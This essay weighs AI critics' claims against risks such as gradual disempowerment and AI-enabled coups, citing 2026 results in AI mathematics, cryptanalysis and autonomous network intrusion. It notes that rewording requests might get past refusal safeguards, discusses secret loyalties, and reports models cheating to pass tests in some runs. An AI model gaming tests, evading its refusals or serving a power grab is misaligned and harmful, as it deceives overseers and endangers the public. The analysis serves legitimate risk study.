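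The 2026 essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that the original essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may explain why people share the original essay, but this reply is no better an argument about AI than the claim that companies predict superintelligence to attract investors.

Slow adoption would protect people against some outcomes much more than others. To make all human labor obsolete, AI would have to spread to nearly every employer. A coup plotter would need it only in the army and a few important offices, and a president could order some of those to adopt it. Armies also adopt technology slowly, but a war can speed them up. Gradual disempowerment could happen at any pace of adoption, because the danger comes from institutions continuing to hand over work to AI, and a slow process is easier to overlook.

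### What each outcome requires

| Outcome | What AI must be able to do | Where it must be in use | Which claim would block it, if true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrenched AI companies | Keep customers and investors paying | Already in use | None |
| Mass surveillance | Read messages and match faces cheaply, with errors the government can tolerate | Police and security agencies with access to the data | Unreliability, where courts insist on accuracy |
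| Partial job loss | Do some tasks acceptably for less than a worker costs | Some employers | Unreliability would limit it; slow adoption would delay it |
| Gradual disempowerment | Do most of the work that firms and governments depend on | Most large institutions | Unreliability; slow adoption, if people used the time to keep control |
| Full obsolescence of labor | Do every job, including physical work, for less than people cost | Nearly the whole economy | Unreliability in any kind of job; slow adoption would delay it |
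| AI-enabled coup | Replace the soldiers and officials who could refuse, and obey illegal orders | The armed forces and a few key offices | Unreliability, including unreliable obedience; slow adoption, if armies were slow too |

The last column omits the claim that AGI is incoherent because none of these outcomes depends on the term. A robot that could hold a parliament building for a coup plotter would be dangerous even if it could not write a poem. Full obsolescence comes closest to what people usually mean by AGI, but it is defined in terms of costs and jobs.

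The outcomes require models to perform well, and some also require them to obey, but none requires the understanding that critics say models lack. An employer can replace a translator with software that has no understanding of the world if customers accept the translations. A lack of understanding would block an outcome only if it made the machines perform badly, as it did with the octopus.

Anthropic tells its Claude models to refuse to help anyone seize illegitimate power. To do that, a model has to recognize such an attempt even when its user describes it as something else. If Bender is right that models only imitate understanding, their refusals may be imitations too, and a plotter might get around this safeguard by rewording the request. But a secret loyalty would be harder to build, because the model would have to understand what its master wants.

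### Results that a machine can check

On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that Anthropic's models had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a question about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. According to Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the proof is 17.4 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, list other results from the same year. In May, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. In September, OpenAI released a proof of the Navier-Stokes problem in fluid dynamics, followed in October by solutions to hundreds of other open questions.

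De Toffoli and Duede argue that none of this is real proof, because a proof should give people an understanding they can share. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind disagrees in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He points out that mathematicians have changed their idea of proof before and already accept arguments too long for any individual to absorb fully. The dispute matters much more to mathematicians, who want to know why a theorem is true, than to someone who only wants to use the result.

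Some critics make the same distinction. Mathematicians deny in the Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof advances understanding as earlier work did. But they also call programs that investigate deep mathematical questions "instruments of power", and warn that scientific power enables other kinds of power that can threaten lives. They want democratic oversight of the companies because they think the technology works.

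Cryptography has closer links to state power. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack that its Claude Mythos Preview model found with one researcher. The target was HAWK, a method of signing digital documents that was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. The attack took 60 hours and cost about $100,000, and it effectively halved HAWK's key strength. For example, a key that once took 2¹²⁸ steps to break would then take 2⁶⁴, about 18 billion billion times fewer. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, without needing to settle whether Claude understood the cryptography.

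In December, the UK AI Security Institute reported a further advance in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). In every completed run, the two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network without human help. The network had strong security and no deliberately planted way in, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never broken into it. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing.

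The test had important limits. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. A plotter attacking a real army's systems would face defenders and might have only one chance. Even so, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their defenses now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

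These results contradict the claim that AI cannot create, if creating means producing something useful that nobody had produced before. They also contradict the prediction that models will fail whenever they meet something new. Bender and Koller could still be right about systems that learn only from text. But developers now also let models attempt problems, run programs and learn from what works, which gives them some of the feedback that Bender and Koller's octopus lacked.

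Bender's description of AI as a set of purpose-built systems no longer fits language models well, though it still fits a program that predicts how proteins fold. The same language model, Claude Mythos Preview, found the attack on HAWK and was the first model to complete an earlier, easier network test at the UK institute.

### Results that are harder to check

Kapoor and colleagues describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended tasks. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both of the agents' papers. Two questions are a small sample, though Epoch AI's test of research ideas also had disappointing results.

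The mathematical proofs are consistent with this gap. Bernhard Riemann had stated his hypothesis precisely, and Lean could reject every faulty step. Aaronson observes that mathematicians have had to retract several AI results that Lean did not check, but none that it did. Brennan and colleagues quote Thomas Wolf of the AI company Hugging Face, who made a related complaint that tests reward AI models for being obedient students and not for challenging what they have learned. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is far harder than any student's exam, but people still chose the problem.

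The results of most government work are hard to check. An official who changes a pension rule may not learn for years whether it was a mistake, and even then people will disagree. Parts of a coup would be easier to check. An attacker knows at once whether he has got into a network, but he can't test in advance whether the public will accept him.

Cheating, such as making a test pass without doing the work, is a separate problem that bears more directly on obedience. In 25 scenarios reported in the security startup Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. Even at 0.8 percent, an agent that did 100 such tasks would have a 55 percent chance of cheating at least once, if the tasks were independent. An ordinary business can often tolerate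 that, but a plotter could not if the plan depended on every report being true.

The models that agreed with false claims about the climate have a different fault. A model that gives in to whoever insists would be a bad adviser to a plotter, since it might tell him that the army would support him when it wouldn't. But it might still obey him reliably, because he could easily talk it out of its objections.

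AI Now's claim that AI is too unreliable for serious use is therefore out of date as a general statement, but it still holds where mistakes are serious and nobody can check the work in time. What remains to be done for full automation or a coup includes a lot of work like this. It is uncertain how long the claim will hold for such work, because companies have a strong incentive to build better ways of checking it.

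### Robots

Physical work remains a major obstacle to both the full obsolescence of human labor and a coup by machines. Amazon announced its millionth robot in July 2025, when it still employed about 1.5 million people. Most of its robots move shelves and packages through buildings designed for them. A general-purpose robot would have to work in places designed for people and handle unfamiliar objects.

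In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for Neo, a $20,000 humanoid robot for the home. 1X planned for a human operator to guide it remotely through chores it couldn't do by itself. Robots have had a year to improve since then, and better AI models should help. But a robot can't practice a task millions of times as easily as a model can practice mathematics, and its mistakes can break things or hurt people. A robot that needs a remote operator also still needs a human worker, who could refuse to take part in a coup.

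Even after capable robots were developed, factories would have to build them. If factories made 100,000 in the first year and doubled their output every year, they would take ten years to make a total of 100 million, which is fewer than the number of workers in the United States. A small group of plotters might need only a few thousand. Manufacturing would therefore delay the end of human labor much longer than it would delay a coup, which is another reason slow adoption offers less protection against a coup.

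Kapoor and colleagues' view has held up best of the four. As they would have expected, AI made great advances in mathematics and security in 2026 without a matching change in employment or finished software. But their view is mainly about speed. If it is right, people have time, but how they will use it is still undetermined.

### How belief in AI moves power

The critics' best counterpoint is that even poor AI can shift power, as Michigan's fraud software did. A manager or minister who believes a system works may give it authority over other people, and the power goes to whoever owns or controls the system.

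In KIRO 7's *UW researcher warns AI hype masks real damage* (2026), Bender gave the example of workers "being displaced because their boss says a machine can do their job". These workers lose their jobs whether or not the boss is right. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) argues that exaggerated claims about AI have encouraged its use in war and health care, and that people unfamiliar with the technology are more likely to accept its mistakes.

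Brennan and colleagues find the same process in decisions about who counts as an expert. If AGI will soon transform medicine and education, the people who build AI seem like the right experts on both, and nurses and teachers lose influence. The expectation of AGI can also make existing institutions seem temporary. A government that expects AGI to make scientific discoveries may see less reason to pay for science.

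President Trump has voiced this belief. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) quotes him telling the United Nations that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. A president who holds this belief has reason both to give AI companies what they ask for and to take control of them.

Belief in the machines' power could even help a coup. Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers join the side they expect to win. If they believed a president's machines were unbeatable, they might not resist, and the machines would never have to fight. But the bluff would be fragile, because a single robot that failed in public could change what every soldier expected the others to do.

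Poor performance limits the effect of hype in business too. Klarna had boasted about its chatbot, but it began hiring human agents again in 2025 after customers noticed bad service and its chief executive admitted that cost-cutting had lowered quality. Michigan's residents had much less choice about the software that accused them, so bad AI can last longer where the people it harms cannot leave.

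This supports the safety researchers' reply. Hype can transfer power only while other people act on their belief, and in principle they can stop believing. Davidson and colleagues fear a ruler who no longer needs anyone's belief or help, which would require machines that actually work. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* makes a more political reply, arguing that the left has refused to engage seriously with AI and so has left the debate to the right. That criticism is unfair to AI Now, which has a detailed policy program. It applies better to critics who treat every report of progress as advertising, because they are likely to be unprepared when some reports are true.

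The two sides may be describing different stages of the same process. Hype can lead to deployment, one of the requirements in the table, long before AI has the necessary capability. Agencies that buy weak systems still give the supplier access to their records, train their staff to follow the software and sometimes let the people who used to do the work leave. The supplier can then install a better model as an update. If an army believed the advertising and bought poor robots, it would already have them when the software improved.
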